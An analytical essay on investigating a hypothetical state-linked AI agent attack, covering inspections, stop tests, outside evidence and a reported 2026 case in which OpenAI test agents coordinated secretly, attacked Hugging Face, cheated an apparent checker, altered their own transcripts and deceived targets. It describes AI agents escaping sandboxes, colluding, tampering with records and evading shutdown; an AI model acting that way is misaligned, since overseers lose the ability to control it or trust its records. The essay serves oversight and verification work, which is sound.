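Visiting a data centre would prove little by itself, because servers look the same whether or not anyone controls the software running on them. Inspectors would also need access to records and people, and each would reveal something that X has a legitimate reason to protect.

| Access to | What it could prove | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Which machines exist, and who can reach them | Military computing sites and their defences |
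| Power records | Whether machines kept working when X said they were off | The scale and timing of X's AI projects |
| Network records | Whether the intrusions came from these machines; whether large files left | Customers, intelligence targets, weak points in the network |
| Chip inventory | How much computing power X can't account for | Industrial capacity; chips bought in breach of export controls |
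| Weights inventory | Which models and declared copies exist; whether the model under test is the one that ran | The names and number of secret models; the models themselves if inspectors take copies |
| Transcripts | What the agent did, and on whose instructions | Customers' data, military tasks, security flaws the agent found |
| Training records | Whether developers had seen the behaviour before; whether other versions exist | Training methods and data, among a company's most valuable secrets |
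| Operators | Who gave orders, who tried to stop the agent, and when | Staff identities and the chain of command |
| Halt systems | Whether an order to stop reaches every machine it should | How an enemy could switch off X's AI |

X would probably offer the power records first, because they do not reveal what the machines were computing. Even so, if the records showed that a data centre's consumption did not drop on the night X says it shut the agent down, X would have to explain why. But steady consumption could also mean that the staff had stopped the agent and left many other jobs running.

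Access to the halt systems may be the hardest to get. To check that a shutdown order works, inspectors have to learn which account sends it, what route it takes and what could block it. An attacker could use the same knowledge to paralyse X's hospitals or to keep a harmful system running. X might agree to show the halt systems to two or three people it had approved, provided they took no notes out of the building.

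### Protecting secrets with managed access

The Additional Protocol allows *managed access*, which lets a state limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, safety or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The limits must still leave inspectors able to answer their question. The chemical weapons treaty has similar rules for challenge inspections, under which a state can cover equipment, put away documents and have inspectors choose a set number of rooms at random to inspect.

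The same treaty also lets a state log off its computers before inspectors enter. That measure would not work in an AI investigation, because the secret and the evidence are often in the same file, and logging off would hide both.

One alternative is for the inspectors to write a query that X's staff run in front of them, so that both sides see only the matching records, such as every connection to the addresses of the four victims' hospitals. The inspectors should first copy and seal the whole log so that they can repeat the search if they later suspect that someone changed the results. For weights, X could hand over only the hashes, which would let inspectors check whether two copies match without seeing their contents.

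Random sampling works less well for transcripts than for rooms. Suppose the inspectors read 200 transcripts chosen at random from 20,000. If 1 percent of the 20,000 show the agent ignoring orders, the chance of missing all of them is about 13 percent (0.99 to the 200th power). If only 20 do, the chance is about 82 percent. A loss of control might depend on a single run, so the inspectors should choose transcripts by time and target, and use a random sample only to check for anything they hadn't thought of.

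Sometimes X will insist that it can't show something. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the question in another way. An AI mandate should include the same rule and require inspectors to record each refusal and what X offered instead.

### Which verification tools work now

Researchers have started to design tools that would make AI inspections less intrusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six mostly independent ways for states to check that others are following rules on large-scale AI. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could give some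 assurance with little preparation, but determined states could probably get around the hardware until much more research is done.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that physical inspection is also possible now. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras as soon as a state let them in, while most of the other mechanisms they describe would take years to develop. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and a covert site may be hard to spot.

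Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. In State X, it may depend on what the government is hiding. If the government ordered the attack, a few disciplined officers might be the only people who know, whereas dozens of engineers would know if a company had spent four days failing to stop an agent. Some of those engineers would probably talk if they could do so abroad, with their families safe.

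Several of the hardware methods depend on *compute accounting*. A data centre's operator declares what its chips did and for how long. Inspectors re-run a sample of that work on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the results match. They then compare the declared chip-hours with the total the chips could have provided, using power readings as a check. If there isn't enough unexplained time for a forbidden project, the data centre passes. Scher and Thiergart call a computing cluster that both sides trust "a tall order", and no investigator could build one during a crisis. But re-running a transcript with the same weights and settings would also be a good way to find out whether X had forged it.

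Some chips can already run a test on a model in a sealed part of the hardware, so that inspectors never see the weights and X can't tamper with the test. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. X could also supply a better-behaved model than the one that caused the incident. To rule that out, inspectors would need a hash of the original model made before the incident, ideally from someone other than X.

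These tools fit State X poorly in two ways. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, but an agent could break into a hospital's network with far fewer chips. Every large data centre in X might pass inspection while a copy of the agent kept running on a rented server. Both papers also deal with a government that wants to cheat, whereas in State X the software under investigation might alter the records itself, whatever the government wants. That is a reason to prefer a separate power meter or network device to the machines' own logs, because an agent would find it much harder to change an instrument that isn't connected to its computer.

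### The stop test

The most direct way to check whether X controls its AI is to have X stop the AI while inspectors watch. Unlike most of the tools above, a basic version of this test needs no new technology. It needs careful preparation, though, because stopping the AI can destroy evidence and the AI might react.

The inspectors would first copy the logs, install their own meters and agree with X on how to keep essential services running. They would then choose when the shutdown takes place, without telling the data centre's staff in advance. A minister would give the order through the usual channels, so that the test covers the government as well as the engineers. The staff would try the ordinary shutdown command before anyone cut the power, because cutting the power erases the machines' working memory and would show at most that X can contain the AI, not that X can control it.

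The inspectors would time each step, from the minister's order to the last output their own instruments recorded. They would also arrange for the hospitals and banks in the four victim countries to watch their networks at the same time. After several quiet days, X would restart the agent on isolated machines, give it a harmless task, change the instructions halfway through and stop it again.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system at the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a useful benchmark, but it comes from one company and covers systems it manages itself. For X, timing would start before the halt order, with a minister who might need an hour to find the right person to call. If the command then took two days to work, inspectors should ask why. The delay would not prove lost control, since X may simply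 have built its systems badly. A fast stop doesn't make a system safe either, because an agent can send a great many requests in 35 seconds.

X could fake either result. To look in control, it might run an obedient model during the test and keep the real one elsewhere, so the inspectors should compare model hashes before the test. Faking a failure is easier. An official who wanted to blame a deliberate attack on a runaway AI could have engineers disconnect the halt command before the test. A failed test therefore counts as evidence of lost control only if the inspectors can trace the command to the machines and see what happened to it there.

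A pass is evidence only about the copies that the inspectors knew of and were watching. The command goes to a list of machines, so it would miss a copy on somebody else's server. If the intrusions continue after everything on the list has stopped, either another copy is running or X's agent was not responsible. If they stop, the known copies may have been responsible, but it is also possible that a hidden copy has stopped intruding or that a human attacker stopped after reading the news. Scher and Thiergart regard monitoring every copy of a deployed model as difficult, and their most promising suggestion is to prevent the weights from leaving the data centre.

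Network records can help inspectors check whether a copy of the weights left the site. If the weights fill one terabyte, sending them out at ten megabytes a second takes about 28 hours and should show up in the records. At one megabyte a second, it takes nearly twelve days and is easier to miss among ordinary traffic. The records won't show a copy carried out on a disk or one that left before the records began. The inspectors should therefore report how many copies stopped running, where they looked for others and which dates the network records covered.

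## Investigating from outside when the state refuses entry

If State X refuses to let inspectors in, they cannot run a stop test or copy the logs. UN commissions of inquiry often have to work from outside the country they are investigating. The one on North Korea, which the Human Rights Council created in March 2013, never entered the country. North Korea announced that it would "totally reject and disregard" the Council's resolution, and ignored or rebuffed every later approach. The commission still produced a detailed report within about seven months of its first meeting.

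### How the North Korea commission worked

Kirby (2014), in *UN Commission of Inquiry on Human Rights Violations*, explains why the commission on North Korea held public hearings, when most earlier commissions had gathered their information informally. Michael Kirby, the chair, had spent 34 years as a judge in Australia, where witnesses normally testify in open court. His staff worried about cost, disruption and the witnesses' safety. But the commissioners expected North Korea to call the witnesses liars, and they wanted outsiders to be able to judge for themselves. More than 80 witnesses and experts testified in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and the commission put the recordings and transcripts online.

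The commission also held over 240 confidential interviews. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014) explains that, in principle, people could testify in public only if they had no close family left in North Korea or if the commission judged that nobody would be at risk. The commission turned down some volunteers whose relatives might have suffered for it. It also declined offers to speak by mobile phone to people still inside the country.

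The commission invited North Korea to send a representative, who could call witnesses and, with permission, question other witnesses. Kirby adds that South Korea had agreed to give the representative diplomatic immunity. North Korea sent no one, and its news agency called the testimony fabricated. The commission asked for proof, received none, and gave the witnesses a chance to answer the accusation. Before publishing, it sent North Korea the full findings and asked for corrections. It also looked for the country's own account in its reports to UN bodies, and included some official figures it could not confirm.

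For an individual incident, the commission generally required a credible first-hand source and independent support from at least one other credible source. According to the UN Human Rights Council's detailed report, first-hand sources included satellite images, authenticated videos, internal documents and North Korea's own admissions. Second-hand testimony could only support a first-hand account, and only if the witness had heard it directly from someone they knew. The commission also assessed the witness separately from the information, because an honest witness can be mistaken.

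These rules mattered in January 2015, when Shin Dong-hyuk, the best-known camp survivor who had testified, admitted that parts of his life story were wrong, including where some of the events had happened. Neither the vetting nor the public hearing had revealed these errors. North Korea said the admission discredited the whole inquiry, but the main findings depended on many other witnesses. An investigation of State X that relied on one escaped engineer would be discredited by a similar admission.

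### What the commission could and could not find

The commission found that North Korean officials had committed crimes against humanity. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) lists the security ministries, the army, the prosecutors, the courts and the ruling party as the main perpetrators, acting under the effective control of central bodies and the Supreme Leader. Investigators can therefore trace abuses to the top of a state without entering it. But this commission studied decades of conduct by large organisations, which had left behind laws, directives and former officials. The intrusions from State X lasted a few days, and a program could have carried them out without any organisation behind it.

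Without access to North Korea, the commission could not confirm many of the most recent abuses that other groups had reported, because people took a long time to escape and longer to feel safe enough to talk. Its potential first-hand witnesses were the 30,000 or fewer people who had left the country, mostly from provinces bordering China, so it knew less about other areas. China also refused to let it visit the border region.

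The commission couldn't count the people in the political prison camps either. Its estimate, reproduced by the Helsinki Committee for Human Rights in Serbia, was 80,000 to 120,000 prisoners in four large camps, a range wider than the average population of one camp. Commercial satellite images confirmed that the four camps existed. The Washington Free Beacon's *Harm in the Hermit Kingdom* reports that the commission asked American intelligence for images of another camp, near the Chinese border, that might show what had happened to the about 20,000 people once held there. The UN Human Rights Council's detailed report says that the commission asked for sharper images, which technologically advanced states almost certainly had, but didn't receive them.

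The UN mission on Myanmar, which reported in 2018 and also had to work without entry, made much more use of digital evidence. It combined 875 interviews with satellite images of at least 392 villages that had been wholly or partly burned or flattened, and it studied military leaders' Facebook posts. The commander-in-chief had posted about an "unfinished job" during the army's operations against the Rohingya minority, and the mission used his words as evidence of the army's intent. X's generals could also reveal their intent in public posts. But if nobody gave an order, there would be no such post to find, and investigators couldn't tell from its absence whether there was no order or the generals had been discreet.

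### What outsiders could see of State X

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in security, investigations and AI to examine what outsiders could detect if an AI were out of control. They sort the traces by who can see them. Anyone can search public code repositories and incident databases. Network operators and online platforms can see some kinds of traffic. Whoever runs the machines keeps the most informative records. They conclude that open sources can reveal anomalies but cannot, on their own, detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

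The paper also excludes cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. That is a reasonable limit for a study, but investigators of State X would have to establish that nobody was using the AI in this way.

**Traffic and victims' logs.** The hospitals and banks can show when the intruder entered, which accounts it used and what it took. This evidence can help show whether an AI system carried out the intrusions. The experts thought the best clue was an attacker that did far more than its goal required. For example, an agent might disguise an entire program where a person might disguise only one function. Another clue is a very sophisticated attack on a trivial target. Timing is less reliable. One agent worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without stopping, but its operator could have told it to take breaks as a person would.

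None of these clues shows who wanted the attack. If X's intelligence service had launched the same agent, it might have disguised the same program. Some clues are also weaker than the paper suggests. Criminal hackers have for years repaired the security holes they used, to keep competitors off machines they control. An interviewee expected a rogue agent to do the same, but the paper says human attackers do nothing comparable.

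Attackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained a forged marker that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers spotted the forgery, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Investigators should therefore be suspicious of traces that point neatly to an AI model from X.

When the paper came out in June 2026, there was no known confirmed incident on which to test its methods. One came the next month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs, from the victim's side, the two ways in and how the agent moved through the company's systems. But Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging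 Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. The explanation that the models' actions were unintended comes from OpenAI's own technical report. The victim could describe the harm, but an account of what people had intended had to come from the operator, and X might never contact its victim as OpenAI did.

**Copies on foreign servers.** A copy of the agent on a rented server in a cooperative country would be the best evidence available outside X. With a court order, investigators could copy the server and read the agent's starting instructions, stored memory and any later commands. They might be able to identify the model, show that it was still running after X had declared the episode over, and look for signs of human direction. Public records of internet addresses and security certificates could help them find such servers.

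A rival of X that had stolen the weights could have set up the copy, so investigators would need to trace who rented the server and how the weights got there. Even if no rival was involved, a copy that had received no commands for a month might be carrying out orders from before it left X. Investigators would also be more likely to find the copies that hid badly, which may not behave like the others.

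If the agent rents access to a model through a commercial provider, the provider may have useful records. One of the experts described monitoring traffic to these companies as the most reliable detection method available. Such monitoring would miss an agent that ran entirely on X's own chips. The bills might also be too small to attract attention. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce five million tokens (fragments of text) a day for about $75.

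**Data centres and power.** Satellite images can show where X has built large data centres. Thermal images can show whether their cooling equipment is giving off heat, and a neighbour that shares X's electricity grid can measure how much power crosses the border. If a large site went cold on the night X says it cut the power, that would support X's claim that it tried to stop the agent. But the site could also have had a fault, or X could have staged the shutdown while the agent ran somewhere else.

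Chip makers' sales and export records help establish how much computing power State X has, but they miss smuggled chips and may include chips that X has leased to foreign customers. They also provide little information about a single agent. An expert told Bollinger and colleagues that a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen chips, or 72 or more for some designs, which is far too few to identify in satellite images. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to other methods, and even this may overstate their value for State X.

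**Emergency measures.** X might close its banks, cut hospitals off from outside networks or disconnect the whole country from the internet. Such measures are evidence of whether the government tried to stop the system and whether the problem had reached services the state depends on. Outsiders would notice some of them almost immediately. When Egypt cut most of its internet connections in January 2011, foreign network companies saw them disappear within minutes. The Egyptian government was trying to stop protests, though, so an internet shutdown in X would not by itself mean that an AI had escaped. X could also stage an emergency, although closing its banks for a week to do so would be expensive.

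**Engineers who leave.** An engineer who has left the country could tell investigators who gave the agent its task, who tried to stop it and whether it obeyed. She might also reach them within days, while her information was still current, which few North Korean refugees could do. But she may have come from a team of only twelve people, so even an anonymous account could identify her to the state. Public hearings would therefore usually be too dangerous for her and her family.

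X could send a false witness, and a genuine witness might tell her hosts what they want to hear in return for asylum. Investigators should ask her about details that the victims have never published, such as the order in which the agent entered four hospitals, without suggesting the answers. Even an honest engineer could mislead them by truthfully saying that nobody on her team had directed the agent, if she didn't know that an intelligence officer was directing it through a separate account.

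### Using intelligence from interested states

The best evidence available from outside X of whether people were directing the agent might be a recording of X's ministers privately ordering it to attack or begging their engineers to stop it. X's rivals are the governments most likely to have such a recording. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence work harder to check than other kinds of verification.

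Investigators should therefore ask for the underlying data. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, governments spent more than a year circulating reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. When the United States gave the documents to the IAEA, the IAEA soon established that they were forgeries. A letter dated 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, which no summary would have revealed. For State X, investigators would need the original recording, the time and place of the call, and enough information about how the recording was obtained to judge whether someone could have altered it. Convincing fake voices are now easy to make, so recognising a minister's voice would prove very little.

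If the supplier refuses, investigators can use its tip to decide where to look but shouldn't base a finding on it. They should also ask for anything in the supplier's files that contradicts the accusation, since a rival has little reason to volunteer it.

When two intelligence agencies agree, they may be relying on the same source. The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one defector, whom German intelligence had questioned and largely kept away from the Americans. He later admitted that he had lied. Independent confirmation of the ministers' call would have to come from a different source, such as a log on a foreign server that recorded a shutdown command in the same minute.

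Companies can be interested parties too. A competitor of X's AI company might exaggerate how dangerous X's model is, and X's company might call a deliberate operation an accident to escape liability. Investigators interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues warned that AI companies sometimes have commercial reasons to publicise dramatic AI behaviour. They pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where people turned out to be running or directing many of the accounts.

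The final report should identify every finding it could not support without a government's secret material, and name the government if possible. Readers who distrust that government could then see how much of the case remains without its material. The North Korea commission did something similar when it identified the underlying sources in the few cases that fell short of its corroboration rule but seemed worth including.

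### What a refusal can show

A refusal is weak evidence about what happened, because the state would have reasons to refuse under almost any of the rival explanations. A refusal helps distinguish between them only if it is much more likely under one than the others.

A selective refusal could be more revealing. If X let investigators into eleven data centres but not the twelfth, and most of the traffic in victims' logs had been traced to the twelfth, investigators would have good reason to concentrate on it, although they still wouldn't know what was inside.

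In the Corfu Channel case, over mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice recognised that a state harmed by events in another state's territory often can't obtain direct proof. The Court allowed such a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. In the same case, Britain refused to hand over certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no adverse conclusion from the refusal.

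Baker and colleagues suggest that a future AI agreement could treat non-cooperation as a violation in itself, or presume that it indicates a deeper one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The first option is safer. If X had promised to admit inspectors, a refusal would break that promise, and other governments could impose a penalty without claiming to know what the agent had done. If they presumed guilt instead, they would punish X for the intrusions because it had protected its secrets. They could also respond in the wrong way, since they would still not know whether they faced a hostile state or an escaped program.

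Without a treaty, investigators could still follow the example of the North Korea commission, which wrote that it could draw inferences "more comfortably" because it had repeatedly offered North Korea a chance to challenge the evidence. The investigators should make X the same offer, with enough detail for it to answer each allegation. If X stays silent, they can rely on evidence that already meets their standard, but they can't use the silence to fill gaps in that evidence.

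### Could outsiders rule out human direction?

Suppose investigators recover five copies of X's agent abroad and find no human commands on any of them. Before the search, they thought it equally likely that someone was directing the agent and that nobody was. If the search had a 60 percent chance of finding commands when someone was giving them, the probability that nobody was directing the agent rises to only about 71 percent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)). If the search had a 95 percent chance, the probability rises to about 95 percent.

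Investigators abroad would not know which of these figures was closer to the truth. An officer at a terminal inside X's data centre could direct the original agent without sending anything to the five copies. He could also have given all the copies their targets before they left, and then gone home. Even a perfect search of every foreign server could therefore miss the people who gave the agents their instructions.

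Proving that someone directed the agent might be much easier than proving that nobody did. A single authentic command from X's intelligence service, choosing a hospital as the next target, could be enough to prove it for that intrusion. To show that nobody gave such commands, investigators would have to account for every channel through which someone could have given them, and most of those channels are inside X. The comparison with North Korea doesn't hold here, because that commission had to show that a chain of command existed, whereas investigators of State X may have to show that none was operating.

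Outsiders could reach firmer conclusions about the later days of the crisis. Suppose that X publicly asks for help on the twentieth day, copies of the agent then attack X's own power grid, and three engineers who left separately each describe failed shutdown commands that match foreign logs. This could still be a deliberate operation, but X would have to be damaging itself, and the engineers would have to be lying consistently or mistaken in the same way. Investigators could reasonably say that X had likely lost control by then, though they might still have no idea whether an officer had launched the agent on the first day.

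Careful investigators working from outside might therefore report that an AI system from X carried out the intrusions, give the dates, and say that they had found no evidence of human direction but could not rule it out. X's rivals would probably quote the last part. If X had lost control, its own records would contain the private orders and failed commands that could clear it of ordering the attack, so it would have a strong reason to let someone read them.

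## Examining the AI's own records: the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

If State X does open its records, investigators will have to work out what an AI system did over days or weeks from logs that the system may have been able to change. The best guide to how hard that is comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let three outside researchers read its agents' transcripts. Their job was easier than investigating State X would be, because OpenAI had invited them and nobody suspected the company of ordering an attack.

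### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. In each exercise, an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from each other. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another in an internal company system, and by 11 July about 700 were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

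Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the attackers were its own models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's employees had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days.

According to the transcripts, agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated checker worked. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the ExploitGym tasks have no permitted solution, and many agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They had read the paper that describes the exercises, and wrote that a checker would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running such a check. Hugging Face would have had little chance of guessing any of this from its own logs.

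### The terms of the inquiry

Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July, as other AI executives demanded details, OpenAI promised a review with external advisers and a public technical report. Five days later, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms and their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

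The three of them spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. They had seven agreed questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- what reasoning they gave
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the exercises themselves contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The terms excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

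None of the seven questions covers whether anyone at OpenAI could have stopped the agents. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including every agent the investigators had identified as a main coordinator of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably killed them, but they don't know which one. In State X, this would be one of the most important moments in the case, because it might show that somebody had ordered the system to stop and that the order had worked. The mandate for investigating X should therefore cover attempts to stop the system, and it should let investigators extend the dates they cover when the evidence points to events outside them.

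OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In return, they kept the right to describe their terms and to state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where noted. X would also insist on redactions, and a similar statement would show readers how much the redactions mattered without revealing the secrets.

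The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An international body with a legal mandate would have less reason to worry about being invited back, but it would still depend on the next state to give it access.

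The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The remaining 5 percent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They interviewed nine researchers and asked the company for the data they wanted.

### Finding out how much was missing

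The investigators started their first visit with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied roughly 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so nobody knew how much of the agents' activity they covered.

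To estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to any of their 285 or so transcripts. With so small a sample, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. After four days on site, the investigators had not seen most of the activity they had come to investigate, and reading the transcripts more carefully would not have revealed this.

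Before the test, the investigators had proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI chose to use the existing set, provided the report described the gaps, because reconstructing the rest would take too long. After the tracing test measured those gaps, OpenAI collected a fuller set and invited the investigators back a third time. It searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the two models that mentioned the message board in the days of the incident. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. By the same tracing test, the agents in the new set had written well over 95 percent of the board's messages. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators estimated that they covered a little over 90 percent of activity on the board.

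The fuller data changed the investigators' account of who was organising the agents. They had first taken PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that was coordinating hundreds of others. While active, this agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. A report based on the earlier transcripts might have left out one of the main organisers.

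The tracing test starts from messages on one board, so its sample would not include an agent that took part in the attack without using the board. The search that produced the transcripts would also have missed such an agent. The investigators found that agents had passed files to each other elsewhere too, though they think this was a small part of the total.

On 6 July, after a related security problem, OpenAI replaced the affected system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there since late June. The investigators saw one transcript from before the replacement and had to take OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing. Engineers in State X would probably erase evidence in the same way, so any access agreement should require operators to save a copy of a system before they repair it.

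Missing records would matter more in State X than they did at OpenAI. A message with no known author may come from an agent whose transcript is missing, or from a person. If 5 percent of 70,000 messages had no known author, one of those 3,500 messages could contain an order to attack a hospital. OpenAI's investigators could accept a gap of that size because nobody was accusing the company of ordering the attack they were investigating.

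### Altered records

The agents had altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the alterations the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The investigators expect the true share to be somewhat higher, partly because their automated search missed some alterations they already knew about.

The investigators can't rule out that the agents made larger changes that nobody noticed. But they argue that if agents had moved on from simple tests to erasing all trace of what they had done, some transcripts would probably show attempts of middling quality, and they found none. This argument is reasonable for a period of six days. It would be weaker for State X if its agent had been running for months, because the machines might have already overwritten the logs that recorded the clumsy attempts.

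The copy of the message board may also be incomplete or altered. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had enough access to the company's systems that deleting or editing messages was feasible. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and saw none succeed, but they had no transcripts from those last days, which fell outside the agreed dates.

When agents gave a reason for altering records, it was always to fool the automated checker, never people, but an altered entry misleads a human reader just as much. The investigators also searched the transcripts for deception aimed at people. The clearest examples involved Hugging Face and other targets, such as when an agent attached a harmless description to malicious code. The investigators warn that their search could have missed a few stronger cases.

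The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the individual actions in between. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them. These estimates were good enough to describe a week in July, but they might not be in State X, where responsibility could depend on whether an intrusion came ten minutes before or after a minister's shutdown order.

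### Using an AI model to investigate itself

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, or a little over two million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one transcript and nearly a hundred working years to read all of them. The investigators had six days on site. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

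These analysis agents sorted the messages, searched the transcripts and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They also made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents' reports came to well over a thousand pages, and the important findings were often hard to find, so the investigators could check only part of the reports.

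The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The first analysis agent to review the malicious code with the harmless description did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

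The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them. They saw no sign of this but weren't confident they would have noticed. The model had already cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity, and the investigators thought that reading about this cooperation might make the model more likely to cooperate again.

Some of the report's findings depend on the analysis agents much more than others. Hugging Face observed the intrusion directly, and the investigators read the most important passages in the original, so those findings are solid. The figures for what share of agents did or wrote something are less reliable, because they depend on how the investigators worded the question. For example, earlier searches with looser criteria found that around 50 percent of agents had expressed interest in altering their transcripts, while the final search found at least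 20 percent.

The investigators still think they could not have done the work in that time without AI. They also think a reasonable human researcher, given the same instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors.

### The UN panel's brief and its critics

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which can assess evidence but not inspect anything, published its assessment of the incident in September 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel found that no human had directed the individual steps. It considers the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The assessment gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of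 control is or when one might happen.

When it announced the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It added that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents.

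These sources are only partly independent of each other. METR's data came from OpenAI, so almost everything the panel knew about the agents' reasoning came from OpenAI's records. Only Hugging Face had separate evidence, which covered what the agents did on Hugging Face's systems.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel drew the wrong lesson and that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules, they say, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They argue that treating the incident as a flaw in the model shifts blame away from the people who built and ran it, and that corporate liability law already offers a remedy.

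There is good evidence of corporate failure. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI unintentionally gave agents impossible tasks, and it restarted the experiments three days after agents had caused an outage in the same internal system. It also concedes in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. It had disabled certain safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do.

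But this evidence explains why the agents could reach Hugging Face better than it explains why they attacked it. Their instructions were to use one specified weakness and nothing else. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, yet more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours joined in. Models that so consistently act against their instructions can fairly be called *misaligned*, whether or not they have minds. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

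The two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI also trained the models. One of its researchers told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed requests from the board. The investigators could not look into this because their terms did not cover training. The panel's brief, in a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, attributes such behaviour to corporate choices about training, testing and deployment. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether governments should respond with better technical controls or with lawsuits, and a fact-finding body doesn't have to settle that.

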